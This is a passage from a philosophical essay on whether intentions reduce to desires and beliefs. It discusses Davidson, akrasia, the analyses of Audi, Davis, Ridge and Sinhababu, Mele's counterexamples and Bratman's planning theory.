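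| Question | 1963 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| What does acting with an intention involve? | A pro-attitude and a belief that cause the action in the right way | These, together with an all-out judgement in favour of the action |
| Is an intention a state of the person? | No | Yes |
| What is it to intend to do something later? | No account given | To make or hold an all-out judgement about doing it, in the light of one's beliefs |
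| Is intending a kind of wanting? | The question does not arise | No, though both are pro-attitudes |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who reduce intention to desire and means-end belief, Sinhababu among them, as turning back to Davidson. They do rely on desire and belief, as he did in 1963, but the description is wrong about his later view. It isn't quite right about his earlier view either, because Sinhababu thinks intentions exist and consist of desires and beliefs, whereas Davidson in 1963 thought there was no such state to reduce.

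One could still call the 1978 view a reduction by broadening the meaning of "belief" or "desire". If an all-out judgement is a belief about what is desirable, then intentions are beliefs, but they aren't combinations of a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. Counting every pro-attitude as a desire would make the reduction trivial. Davidson asked whether we can understand an all-out judgement without using the notions of intention or will. He did not claim to have shown that intentions are a familiar kind of wanting that we can pick out without those notions. Ferrero, in a chapter on Davidson's theory, interprets the later view as treating intentions as distinct, irreducible states, but notes that Davidson says much more about what they are not than about what they are.

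In 2022 the philosopher Hossein Khani went further and read Davidson as holding a theory like Crispin Wright's. On Wright's theory, what a person intends depends on her own judgements about what she intends. If she has the necessary concepts, is paying attention and isn't deceiving herself, she intends to do something exactly when she judges that she intends to do it. This theory is not reductive, since it uses the notion of intention to describe her judgements.

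Davidson's all-out judgement is instead about whether the action is desirable. Hossein Khani argues that the difference is harmless because Davidson identifies intending to do something with judging it all-out desirable, so we can replace "doing it is desirable for her" with "she intends to do it". This step looks mistaken, since Davidson identifies the intention with the *judgement* that the action is desirable, not with the action's *being* desirable. The substitution Davidson allows would turn "she judges that she intends to go" into "she judges that she judges going to be desirable". That is a thought about her own mind, and she can judge going to be desirable without having it. Hossein Khani is right that Davidson gave up the reduction, but one can accept this without attributing Wright's theory to Davidson.

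### Acting against one's own judgement

If intentions are judgements about what is desirable, it is hard to see how people can intend to do what they think worse. Davidson had already discussed this problem in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). He wanted to keep three claims, each of which seemed self-evident to him:

1. If a person wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *x* intentionally if she does either of them intentionally.
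2. If she judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then she wants to do *x* more than *y*.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their judgement that, all things considered, it would be better to do something else that they believe they can do.

The first two claims appear to rule out the third. Actions of the kind the third claim describes are akratic. Akrasia differs from giving up a resolution, which someone can do without thinking that she is acting for the worse. It also need not involve temptation or vice. In Davidson's example, a man relaxing in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may ruin his night's sleep. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong, and he wearily gets up.

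The second claim is the easiest to reject, since people often say that they don't want to do what they think best. Davidson suspected that they are then using "want" for what attracts them personally, or "best" for what convention requires. Plausibly, someone who sincerely thinks she ought to do something has at least some inclination to do it, but the second claim says that she wants to do it *more* than the alternatives. Davidson conceded that it was hard to defend this claim conclusively without begging the question.

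His own solution starts from weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes rain unlikely. A forecaster who observes both should not conclude that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. She should say how likely rain is *relative to* each piece of evidence, and then relative to all of it. Davidson treated "prima facie" in the same way, as a relation between a verdict and the reasons for it. If *r* is some set of reasons, and *e* is everything the person considers relevant, there are three judgements to keep apart:

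- prima facie: pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*)
- all things considered: pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*)
- all-out: *a* is better than *b*

An all-things-considered judgement is a kind of prima facie judgement. It is still relative to a set of reasons, so it can't contradict an all-out judgement. The man in bed judges that staying there is better relative to everything he considers relevant, and also judges, all-out, that getting up is better. If the second claim concerns only all-out judgements, all three claims can be true.

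The man is still irrational. He violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is that people should perform the action they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. He has a reason for brushing his teeth, but none for ignoring his better reason to stay in bed. His all-out judgement need not result from bad reasoning, because beliefs and desires can cause a judgement without being the person's reasons for it.

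Davidson's solution allows one kind of akrasia but rules out another. If intentions are all-out judgements, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out, a person can never act against an all-out judgement, since that judgement is her intention. Yet people seem to do this. A smoker might accept that one action is better than another if and only if the balance of reasons favours it. She thinks the balance favours quitting, so she concludes that quitting is better, with no qualification about which reasons she has considered. She then lights a cigarette. John McDowell and other critics press this objection, and it seems right, because the only reason to deny that she has made an all-out judgement in favour of quitting is that Davidson's theory requires us to.

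Ferrero raises a related problem about time. Someone can judge at noon that she should make a phone call at three, know when three o'clock comes, and still not make the call. Davidson could say that she has abandoned her judgement by then, but she may insist all afternoon that she ought to be on the phone.

### Can an evaluative theory survive akrasia?

*Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will* (Henden, 2004) tries to save Davidson's theory by weakening the judgement. Henden imagines a party guest who has an important day at work tomorrow and judges that she should go home, but accepts another drink. On Davidson's view, she concludes that drinking is better than going home, which she would sincerely deny. Henden compares this to thinking that all the available evidence favours a link between smoking and cancer, yet concluding that there is no link. We would call that lunacy,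 and ordinary weakness of will is not so extreme.

Henden proposes instead that to intend to do something is to judge it "action-worthy", meaning good enough to do. The guest can therefore intend to have the drink because she thinks it worth having, even if she doesn't think it better than going home. He also replaces the principle of continence with a less demanding rule, on which a person can rationally conclude that an action is worth doing unless defeating considerations occur to them, or they believe that a reasonable investigation might well turn some up. The guest breaks this rule because she already knows of a defeating consideration, tomorrow's work. She attends to the pleasure of the drink and perhaps tells herself that one more won't matter.

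This is a more believable picture of many akratic people. But it works only if the guest leaves herself some room for doubt. A guest who thinks, without qualification, "this drink is not worth it" and drinks it anyway is as much of a problem for Henden as the smoker is for Davidson.

The weaker judgement also fits some intentions badly. In a case Henden takes from David Charles, the driver of a runaway tram can steer but not stop. He knows that there are men working on one of two tracks, and thinks it somewhat more likely that they are on the left, so he decides to go right. He is too unsure to judge that going right is better. Henden says that he judges only that going right *appears* action-worthy. However, someone can think that an action appears worth doing and still be making up his mind, whereas the driver has decided. (Michael Bratman's separate objection, that people can choose between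 options they judge equally good, is also among those Henden tries to answer.)

A more radical response is to separate what people are motivated to do from what they judge good. Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, warns that this makes it hard to explain why akratic people act freely, or how they differ from people acting under a compulsion. If the smoker's desire overpowers her judgement, she starts to look like an addict who can't help smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his later solution distinguishes two ways of representing an action as the thing to do. One constitutes intending, and akratic people act against the other. This keeps a link between intention and the good, but it needs an independent account of the first way of representing an action, which may otherwise just be intention under another name.

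*Intention and Normative Belief* (Chislenko 2016) places Davidson in a tradition, going back to Plato, which holds that people do only what they see as good, or best, or what they ought to do. In later work, Chislenko defends that tradition by accepting that akratic people have contradictory beliefs. For example, a smoker who believes that she ought to quit also believes that she ought to smoke. This is possible, since people do sometimes contradict themselves. But it implies that when she sincerely denies that she ought to smoke, she is wrong about what she believes, and we have no reason to think so apart from the theory.

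A simpler description of the smoker is that she judges quitting to be better but has decided to smoke. Henden discusses philosophers who accept this description and take her practical conclusion to be "I shall smoke" rather than "smoking is better". On their view, her intention doesn't conflict with her value judgement. They can also partly answer Tenenbaum's worry, because the smoker has made a decision, while someone acting compulsively may not have.

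But a reductionist can just as easily say that her desire to smoke is stronger than her desire to quit and guides what she does. He then has to reject Davidson's second claim and explain the difference between akrasia and compulsion in terms of desires and beliefs. Akrasia is therefore good evidence against identifying intentions with judgements about what is best, but it doesn't settle whether they consist of desires and means-end beliefs.

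## Can a strongest desire plus the right beliefs amount to an intention?

If a smoker's intention to smoke is just her stronger desire plus suitable beliefs, a reductionist should be able to list the desires and beliefs that make it up. Davidson never gave such a list, but others did. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* names Robert Audi and Monroe Beardsley among the philosophers who explicitly defend the reduction. Audi's 1973 list is one of the earliest, and later reductionists have mostly tried to fix its faults.

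### Audi and Davis

On Audi's analysis, which Tolvanen quotes in full, a person intends to do something if and only if she meets three conditions:

1. She believes that she will do it, or that she probably will.
2. She wants to do it, and has not temporarily forgotten that she wants to.
3. She has no incompatible want, or set of wants, that is at least as strong. If she does have one, she has temporarily forgotten it, doesn't believe she has it, or has forgotten that she can't satisfy both.

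The third condition explains how Davidson could want to go to London without intending to.

The analysis doesn't require any connection between the belief and the desire. Audi considered someone who wants to insult an acquaintance and expects that an involuntary grimace of his will do it. Audi accepted that this person intends the insult. Wayne Davis gave a harder case for the analysis in 1984. Someone pushes John out of a helicopter over a trout pond where John's arch-enemy is fishing. John wants to scare the fish and expects to do so when he hits the water. He seems to meet all three conditions, but he surely doesn't intend to scare them.

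Davis solved this by requiring that the belief come from the desire. On his analysis, a person intends something to happen if and only if she desires it, believes that this desire will motivate her to bring it about, and therefore believes that it will happen. The desire and the belief about its effects must both explain her expectation and be her grounds for it. John bases his expectation that he will scare the fish on the fact that he is falling, so he doesn't intend to scare them. Davis could also drop Audi's third condition, because a person who knows that she has a stronger competing desire won't expect the weaker one to move her.

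This makes every intention a prediction based on a person's own desires. That seems too much to ask of a toddler reaching for a biscuit, who may have no beliefs about what his desires will lead him to do. Both analyses also exclude people who doubt that they will succeed, such as Davidson's man with the ten carbon copies. Audi kept the connection with belief. In *Intention, cognitive commitment, and planning* (1991), he defended his view against a critic and described intending as both a cognitive and a motivational commitment to action.

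### Ridge's desire to stop deliberating

Michael Ridge's "Humean Intentions" (1998) takes its name from David Hume, who held that reason cannot move anyone to act without a passion. Ridge asks for less belief than Audi and Davis and for one more desire. On his analysis, a person intends to do something if and only if:

1. She desires to do it.
2. She does not believe that doing it is beyond her control.
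3. Her desire is predominant, meaning that she has no desire at least as strong for something that she takes to compete with it and does not believe to be beyond her control.
4. She desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do it, unless new and relevant information comes to light.

The man with the carbon copies meets the second condition, but John doesn't, because he knows that he can't help hitting the water. Ridge uses the fourth condition to answer Bratman's objection that someone can want one thing most and still not regard the question of what to do as settled.

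Whether the fourth condition succeeds depends on what a desire is. Ridge counts a person as desiring something if she is disposed either to take what she believes are the necessary means to it or to feel pleasure on coming to believe that it is so. Tolvanen points out that, by this definition, someone could desire not to deliberate merely because she would be pleased to find that she had stopped, and she might still carry on deliberating. Ridge also doesn't require this desire to be stronger than any desire to keep deliberating. He could easily add that requirement, but to solve the first problem he would have to change his definition of desire.

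Sinhababu objects that Ridge's fourth condition, a desire not to deliberate, misdescribes what deciding is like. He thinks that a desire directs a person's attention to whatever bears on satisfying it, so that a hungry person entering a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table. A desire not to deliberate would make a person watch her own mind for signs of deliberation and look for ways to stop it. Deliberation normally ends without any such effort, though people short of time sometimes tell themselves to stop second-guessing. Someone with a free afternoon may not care whether she goes on deliberating, and on Ridge's analysis she could not then intend what she has just decided to do.

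Ridge could reply that he means only a disposition to stop, which needn't involve caring about it or paying attention to it. But then his fourth condition is a disposition that Bratman also attributes to people with intentions, except that Ridge calls it a desire. Ridge recommends adding a further desire or belief whenever a critic finds a property of intentions that the analysis lacks. Such additions are informative only if there is independent evidence that people have the extra desires.

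### Sinhababu's conditions

Sinhababu leaves out the desire not to deliberate. On his 2013 account, a person intends that something happen if there is some behaviour and some situation for which the following are true:

1. She desires that the thing happen.
2. She believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the thing more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to begin the behaviour without any further practical reasoning.

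For example, the operator desires to catch the morning train. She believes that her alarm will ring at six on Wednesday, and that getting up then would make her more likely to catch it. If she thought the alarm was ringing now, she would start to get up. Sinhababu identifies her intention with her desire to catch the train, and the other two conditions must hold for that desire to be an intention. He adds that his arguments would work equally well if the intention included the belief.

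He says "if", so these are sufficient conditions, not a conceptual analysis. He takes them to be sufficient for any possible creature, so a creature that met them without having the intention would refute his view. A human being who had an intention without meeting them would also refute it.

The second condition requires very little confidence. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends the ball to go in, even though he knows it probably won't.

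Kieran Setiya, who rejects the reduction, thinks that acting intentionally takes more belief than this. He holds that, necessarily, someone who is doing something intentionally believes that she is doing it, or is at least more confident of it than she would otherwise be. (He makes an exception for things she does by doing something else that meets this condition.) Sinhababu agrees that people usually know what they are doing, because their desires draw their attention to it, but denies that they have to. He imagines Bridget, a fidgety child who bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard falsely tells her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will freeze and only seem to herself to be bouncing, and she is 99 per cent sure that he is right. The wizard then summons a demon that eats anyone who isn't bouncing, and she bounces intentionally to save herself. She now thinks there is only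 a 1 per cent chance that she is bouncing, whereas she would have been sure of it without the intention.

Tolvanen replies that we should compare Bridget's confidence with what it would be if her unintentional bouncing had stopped. But she would still have been bouncing if she had not formed the intention, so this comparison does not show how confident she would otherwise have been. Although the case is fanciful, it is enough to refute a claim about necessity.

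### Motivational force

Sinhababu's third condition depends on which of a person's desires would win. He calculates the motivational force behind a behaviour by multiplying the strength of the desire by the rise in the probability, as she sees it, that the desire will be satisfied:

force = strength × (probability if she acts − probability if she does not)

Suppose the operator has one free evening before her trip. She wants Thursday's meeting to go well, with a strength of 10, and thinks that preparing tonight would raise the probability of that from 0.2 to 0.5. The force in favour of preparing is 10 × 0.3 = 3. She also wants a good evening with friends, with a strength of 4, and thinks that joining them would raise the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.6. The force in favour of joining them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Joining them would make more difference to the probability, but she cares less about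 the evening than the meeting. Preparing has the greater force, so she intends to prepare.

On her way home she sees her friends laughing at a table in a restaurant window. Sinhababu (2009) argues in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* that vivid images of what a person desires give the desire more power to move her. If the sight doubles the strength of her desire for company to 8, the force becomes 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is more than 3, and she goes in. Neither pair of probabilities has changed, because she already knew that her friends would be there and enjoying themselves. Sinhababu uses a similar example against Bratman's view that intentions resist reconsideration. Susie intends to leave Robert, who is charming but steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she still changes her mind when he does.

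The figures are invented, and at present nobody could measure them. Sinhababu's 2017 book *Humean Nature* makes a stronger claim about vivid images, that a desire's effects increase in proportion to their vividness. Miyazono, commenting on the book, asked what vividness is. Sinhababu (2018), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, had no precise account, but suggested that what people perceive is usually more vivid than what they imagine, that attending to something makes it more vivid, and that particular things are easier to picture vividly than general ones. He also granted that his theory understands a desire's strength in one way when explaining motivation and in another when assessing rationality. He could therefore say that the operator did what she was most motivated to do when she went into the restaurant, but that it was not rational.

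Without a measure of vividness, one can explain any change of mind afterwards by saying that some image must have been vivid enough. Sinhababu can partly answer this objection, because he thinks that desires not only move people to act but also direct attention and cause pleasure or displeasure when their objects become more or less likely. If the operator hardly noticed her friends and felt nothing when she saw them, that would be evidence against his explanation. It would not be conclusive, since he allows that a strong desire can produce less feeling than the weaker one it defeats if its object is less vivid.

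These other effects also give him a notion of desire that doesn't make the reduction true by definition. People do many things they take no pleasure in contemplating, which may be a problem for this view. Tolvanen imagines someone who is blackmailed into committing fraud, and finds a reply in Sinhababu's book. The pleasures belong to desires for things wanted for their own sake, and she wants to commit the fraud only as a means. She would instead feel relief at escaping the blackmailer's threat.

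### How a desire and a belief combine

A person can have a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it, without putting the two together. In *Humean Nature*, Sinhababu therefore adds that the desire and the belief must be *combined* to form an intention. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, objects that Sinhababu uses "combine" in two senses. In his account of practical reasoning, a desire for an end combines with a belief about the means to produce a new desire for the means. In his account of intention, combining joins a desire and a belief the person already had, without producing a new state. King thinks it would be more natural to identify an intention with the new desire to act.

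King also finds Sinhababu's explanation of combining incomplete. He says that a desire and a belief combine when the desire directs attention to the belief's content. She compares this to explaining magnetism by saying that magnets snap together whenever they are close enough. As she says, this is a gap in the theory and not a refutation. But a reductionist has to be able to describe combining without using the notion of intention. If the only way to tell whether a desire and a belief have combined is to check whether the person has formed an intention, the analysis is circular.

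King also worries about intentions to do something improbable. Sinhababu holds that people avoid forming conflicting intentions because they usually believe they will do what they intend. But the basketball player doesn't believe he will score, so King asks what prevents him from also intending to miss by exactly six inches to the left, which is just as unlikely. She suggests that he intends to *try* to score and believes he will try, and that this belief rules out trying to miss. That seems a good repair, though Sinhababu's theory has to explain why people form the additional intention.

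The third condition fits vague intentions poorly. Sinhababu's own examples include a student who intends to do something, someday, to reduce global poverty. The condition requires her to act without further practical reasoning once she believes the day has arrived, but Tolvanen observes that the student would instead start working out what to do. Sinhababu allows her to have only a rough idea of what she will do, but that may not be enough to act on.

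### Wanting most without intending

Alfred Mele argued that a person can be most strongly motivated to do something without intending to do it, and can intend to do something that she is more strongly motivated not to do. Three of his cases have been especially troublesome for reductionists:

- Alan is more strongly motivated to humiliate Carl at a party later today than to do anything he takes to be incompatible with it. He thinks it would be wrong and decides to resist. His past efforts to resist such desires have succeeded only a quarter of the time, so he expects that he will probably humiliate Carl.
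- A mother with agoraphobia is more strongly motivated to miss her son's wedding than to attend it, and expects to miss it. But she has sought professional help and is still trying to overcome her fear.
- A man decides to pet a snake, but turns out to be too frightened to do it. Mele thinks that he may have been more strongly motivated not to pet it even when he decided to.

The table shows whether the person has the intention in these cases and two earlier ones, first as most people would probably judge and then according to each analysis. The answers assume that Mele describes people's motives accurately and that a firm expectation counts as a belief.

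| Does the person intend to ... | Ordinary judgement | Audi | Davis | Ridge | Sinhababu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scare the fish? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| make ten carbon copies? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| pet the snake? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| miss the wedding? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| humiliate Carl? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Audi's analysis gives the right answer about the snake because the man doesn't believe that he has the stronger contrary desire. Ridge's analysis makes no exception for contrary desires that the agent doesn't believe he has. Tolvanen replies on the reductionist's behalf that a tendency to be frightened isn't yet a desire. Until the snake appears, nothing outweighs the man's desire to pet it, and his motivation changes when he becomes afraid. This description is at least as plausible as Mele's, and it saves Ridge's analysis from the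 counterexample.

Sinhababu's third condition still fails. It concerns what the man would do if he believed that the snake was in front of him, and he would freeze. Tolvanen suggests reading the condition as only about the desire and the belief, which would produce enough force if fear didn't interfere. But Sinhababu also uses the condition to exclude desires that would lose to stronger ones, and this reading would let many of them in.

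The reply about the mother is that she most wants to attend the wedding without being afraid. This would explain why she is seeking treatment, and it means that missing the wedding is not her predominant desire. Again, this helps the analyses that mention predominant desires more than it helps Sinhababu's. If the mother believed that the wedding was today, she would stay at home, because the treatment hasn't worked yet. Sinhababu's conditions therefore imply that she intends to miss the wedding, even though she is doing her best to attend it.

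Hugh McCann raised a more general problem in 1986. People sometimes intend to do what they most want and sometimes what they judge best. When these differ, we can't work out what someone intends just from knowing both. Tolvanen offers the reply that only the strongest desire produces an intention, so that a smoker who sincerely says "I intend to quit" is deceiving herself if she most wants to smoke. This may be true of some smokers, but if it were true of all of them, there would be hardly any difference between failing to carry out an intention to quit and never having had one.

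Sinhababu gave a better answer to a different critic, Bagnoli. Her *Reflective Efficacy* (2018) argues that his reductive approach cannot deal with rational deliberation or with people's authority over their own actions. Her example is Al, who is on a spaceship and intensely wants to use up the supplies at once, but holds back because he judges that he ought to save them. Sinhababu replies that the judgement can move Al through a desire to do what is important. Al may also want to provide for the future or for other people. Two weaker desires can together outweigh a stronger one, as forces of 2 and 2 would overcome a force of 3. A person therefore intends what she judges best when the desires favouring it have the greater total force. As evidence that desires are involved, Sinhababu notes that people who can resist such a temptation would feel bad if they found they had left nothing for anyone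 else.

All four analyses still get Alan's case wrong. Davis's requirement that the belief come from the desire doesn't help, because Alan expects to humiliate Carl on the grounds that he wants to and that this desire will probably move him. Ridge's fourth condition doesn't help either. Alan has decided *not* to humiliate Carl, so he may well want to stop deliberating about it.

Ridge gave two replies. The first is that if Alan humiliated Carl at the party and then said he hadn't intended to, nobody would believe him. But Mele's claim is about what Alan intends beforehand, and Alan could form the intention at the party. The second is that Alan does intend to humiliate Carl, but also has a second-order attitude (an attitude about his own desires or intentions) that opposes this. That wouldn't be strange if the attitude were only a wish, but Alan has decided to resist. As Tolvanen points out,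 if that decision gives him an intention to resist, Ridge has to say that Alan has two conflicting intentions. Alan seems instead to have made up his mind to resist while doubting his own willpower.

A reductionist could add that a desire is not an intention while the person is trying to defeat it. Mele's description supports this, since Alan is more strongly motivated to try to master his desire than to let it take its course. He might ask a friend to keep him away from Carl, and he won't spend the afternoon thinking up insults. This condition gives the right answer about both Alan and the mother, and it mentions only desires, beliefs and their effects. But suppose Alan has decided to resist when the time comes and has nothing to do about it until then. He isn't trying to defeat his desire this afternoon, yet he still doesn't intend to humiliate Carl.

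## What does intention do that desire does not?

Alan most wants to humiliate Carl at the party, but he has decided not to. The reductive analyses can't easily explain why he doesn't intend to humiliate him. A natural explanation is that Alan has settled what to do, against his strongest desire. Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on this idea of settling. He started by asking what intentions do for the people who have them, rather than what intentions consist of, and argued that desires don't do the same.

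### A strong desire to go to the library

In an example from Bratman's 1987 book, which Sinhababu quotes, Bratman has a predominant desire to go to the Tanner library at noon. He might still be thinking seriously about taking the afternoon off and going to a concert. If so, he wants to go to the library more than he wants to do anything else, but he doesn't yet intend to go. Bratman thinks that if he did intend to go, three further things would be true of him:

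- The intention would control his conduct. When he saw that it was noon, he would normally set off without asking himself again whether to go.
- The intention would resist reconsideration. He would be disposed not to reopen the question unless he learned something new and relevant.
- He would reason from the intention to the means. For example, he would look at the bus timetable and form a further intention to catch a particular bus.

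This is a functional account. It identifies a state by what it does, as we might identify a thermostat by its effect on the heating, and doesn't say what the state is made of. In 1984 Bratman described his argument against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires as only indirect. He would sketch a theory of intention that didn't rely on the reduction, and if the theory was plausible, that would count against the reduction. A reductionist can therefore accept nearly everything Bratman says about what intentions do, and reply that a desire and a belief can do the same things.

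### Why people make plans

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people make decisions in advance, though they could in principle wait until it was time to act. First, people are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and there is often little time when the moment to act arrives. Second, people need to coordinate their own actions over time, and to coordinate with one another.

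His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, so he still has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he compares them for speed, convenience and cost. He doesn't weigh the pleasure of seeing his friend against the convenience of the limousine, as he might if he merely wanted to see his friend.

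Plans can't do this work unless they fit together. Bratman therefore thinks that intentions are subject to norms that don't apply to desires:

- Consistency: it should be possible for a person to do everything she intends if her beliefs are true.
- Agglomeration: it should be rational for her to intend together whatever she rationally intends separately.
- Means-end coherence: if she intends an end, and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends certain means, she should intend those means by the time they are needed.

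In 1984 Bratman wanted to play basketball and wanted to finish a paper on the same day, and knew that he couldn't do both. Having both desires wasn't irrational, but intending to do both would have been. Someone can also want to learn Greek for years without looking for a teacher. If she intends to start this term and knows that she needs a teacher, she has to do something about finding one.

Plans are also of little use if people constantly rethink them. Suppose a woman arrives at a theatre to see a play and learns that a string quartet is performing nearby. She would enjoy the concert more, by 2 units, but thinking it over and changing her arrangements would be 3 units of trouble. She does better to see the play, even though she would have chosen the concert if she had stopped to reconsider. She can't work this out in advance, because working it out is part of the trouble. Bratman concludes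 that people have to rely on habits about when to reconsider, and that these habits are reasonable if they do enough, in the long run, to satisfy the person's rational desires.

This explains why planning is useful, but it doesn't show that planning requires a new kind of state. In the lecture notes *Bratman on Intention*, Holton (2009) asks whether a mere judgement would cut deliberation short as well as an intention does. Often it would. If a woman has judged that the play is the best way to spend her evening, and she habitually doesn't reopen such questions, she gets much of the same benefit.

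### Can desires do the same work?

Sinhababu answers Bratman one fact at a time. On the control of conduct, he replies that desires are best known for moving people to act. A desire to go to the library may not get anyone there by itself, but it can when combined with a belief about how to get there. He objects that Bratman argues against identifying an intention with a predominant desire, when he should be arguing against the view that an intention consists of a desire and a belief.

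This is fair, but Bratman could add the belief to his example. Someone who most wants to go to the library, and knows the way, can still be considering the concert. Sinhababu's analysis correctly implies that this person does not yet intend to go to the library, because it requires that the desire and belief would make the person start to act *without further practical reasoning*, and this person would reason further. The reply therefore depends on his account of how a desire and a belief combine, in which King found a gap.

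Sinhababu's account may also link intention to action too strictly. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* argues that people can irrationally fail to act on an intention to do something now. A man might intend to get up this minute and still stay in bed. Bratman can allow for this because he says only that intentions *normally* control conduct. On Sinhababu's account, the man doesn't have the intention, because his desire and belief haven't made him start to get up. Sinhababu could add "normally" too, but he would then have to explain what is normal without appealing to what intentions are supposed to do.

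Sinhababu divides resistance to reconsideration into two phenomena. The first, which he calls nonreconsideration, is that people don't keep reopening questions they have settled. He thinks this needs no special explanation, since people don't keep rethinking their beliefs either. On his view, we only need to explain why they sometimes start.

He seems right about cases in which nothing new has happened, but the comparison with belief is weaker when something has. If a woman notices good evidence against one of her beliefs, the inconvenience of changing her mind doesn't justify keeping it, whereas the inconvenience of changing her plans can justify seeing the play. But a reductionist can explain this too, by her desire to avoid the inconvenience. *5. The will*, a blog post whose author thinks that intention is irreducible, offers a partial explanation that also relies on desire. Someone who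 remembers an intention, and values being strong-willed, may come to feel a desire to carry it out.

Sinhababu adds that his theory explains why some intentions last longer than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after the first, because his hunger has gone. The American politician Nancy Pelosi kept her intention to establish universal health care through many setbacks, because her desire for it didn't depend on hunger or on what she had just seen. Sinhababu doubts that Bratman can explain the difference. But Bratman's 1992 paper allows a relevant change of desire to prompt reconsideration, so he can also explain why the hungry man might change his mind.

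The second phenomenon is exclusion. Having one intention normally keeps a person from forming another that conflicts with it. Sinhababu explains this by people's beliefs about what they will do. At eight in the morning, Mike believes that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library and will then go. He does not yet want to go, but his belief still stops him from planning to be somewhere else at noon, just as his belief that he won't be Pope at noon stops him from intending to issue a papal bull then. Since the belief is enough to exclude other plans when there is no intention, Sinhababu thinks it is also what excludes them when there is one.

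He supports this by comparing strong and weak beliefs. Tanya changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar, and her belief about what she will order changes each time. But when she firmly intends to accept an excellent job, she also firmly believes she will accept it and doesn't plan on anything else.

These examples show that intentions and beliefs about the future usually change together, but not that the belief keeps the intention in place. Tanya is sure she will take the job because she knows she has made up her mind. Mike can ask a friend to stop him from going to the library if he dislikes the idea of spending noon there, which he could not sensibly do if he intended to go. He treats the trip as something that is going to happen to him, rather than as something he is going to do, as he would if he had decided on it. So Sinhababu has explained why Mike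 won't make plans that depend on his being elsewhere, but not why someone who intends to do something doesn't also plan to prevent it.

Sinhababu again appeals to the way desires direct attention to explain reasoning about means. A person who wants to go to the library notices the buses that go there, and forms an intention to catch one. This explains well how people come to think about means. But people who are still undecided also look up buses, sometimes to help them decide. Someone who intends to go has to find *some* way of getting there or give up the intention, while someone who merely wants to go can let the matter drop. A theory about what catches a person's attention doesn't explain this difference, because the difference concerns what she ought to do.

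### Are inconsistent intentions irrational or only rare?

Sinhababu says he isn't giving an account of what makes action rational, but his explanation of exclusion does account for some irrationality. For example, Tim intends to stay at the cinema from six to eight, and also intends to be at a restaurant at seven. On Sinhababu's account, Tim believes both that he will be at the restaurant at seven and that he won't. Contradictory beliefs are irrational as well as rare, so Tim is irrational, and we don't need a separate norm for intentions to explain why.

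This works only if people believe that they will do what they intend, and Sinhababu holds that they sometimes lack this belief. Suppose a forgetful man intends to ring his sister at eight tonight, and also intends to ring his brother at eight. He doubts that he will remember either call, so his beliefs don't contradict each other. Something still seems wrong with his plans, because if he remembers both calls, he will have to decide again which to make. A reductionist could criticise him because he may keep one of them waiting, which he doesn't want to do, but that criticism doesn't apply if neither is expecting a call.

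Bratman's norm has its own difficulty, which he raised in 1984 with a case about video games. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, trying to hit a target in each. The games are hard, and he gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is a sensible way to improve his chances. If he hits the first target, he surely hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he would also have intended to hit the second, because he was trying equally hard to hit both. His intentions would then have been inconsistent with his belief that he couldn't hit both.

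Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later book describes the player as having a "guiding desire" to hit each target and as intending only to try. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions. Bratman also gives Sinhababu some support by conceding that a desire can guide a person's conduct without being an intention. On Sinhababu's conditions, the player intends to hit each target and isn't irrational. This description is simpler, but anyone who accepts it has to treat consistency as a norm with exceptions.

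### Can a decision create a reason?

The simplest explanation of the norms would be that deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it. Bratman rejected it because of the "bootstrapping" problem, which Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, traces to a 1981 article by Bratman. Suppose a woman's reasons for staying at home have a weight of 6, and her reasons for going out have a weight of 5. She irrationally decides to go out. If her decision adds a reason with a weight of 2, the reasons for going out now weigh 7, so she ought to go, and her irrational choice has become rational just because she made it.

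The result is worse when the aim is wicked. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim by adopting the goal of killing him. Treating intentions as reasons also makes them too weak. Reasons can outweigh one another, but a person who intends an end and refuses to intend the means she knows are necessary is incoherent, however strong her other reasons are.

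People often have more reason to carry out a decision once they have made it, but this is usually because of something they have done since. In an example of Raz's, someone has equally good reasons to see two films and decides on the first. If he then buys a ticket for it, he has a better reason to see it. If he absent-mindedly buys a ticket for the second, he has a reason to change his mind. In both cases the new reason comes from the ticket, and he would have it even if he had never formed an intention.

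A reductionist can easily avoid bootstrapping. If Sinhababu is right, the woman who decides to go out already had the desire that is now her intention. That desire has become ready to produce action, but her decision has not added a new desire for her to weigh.

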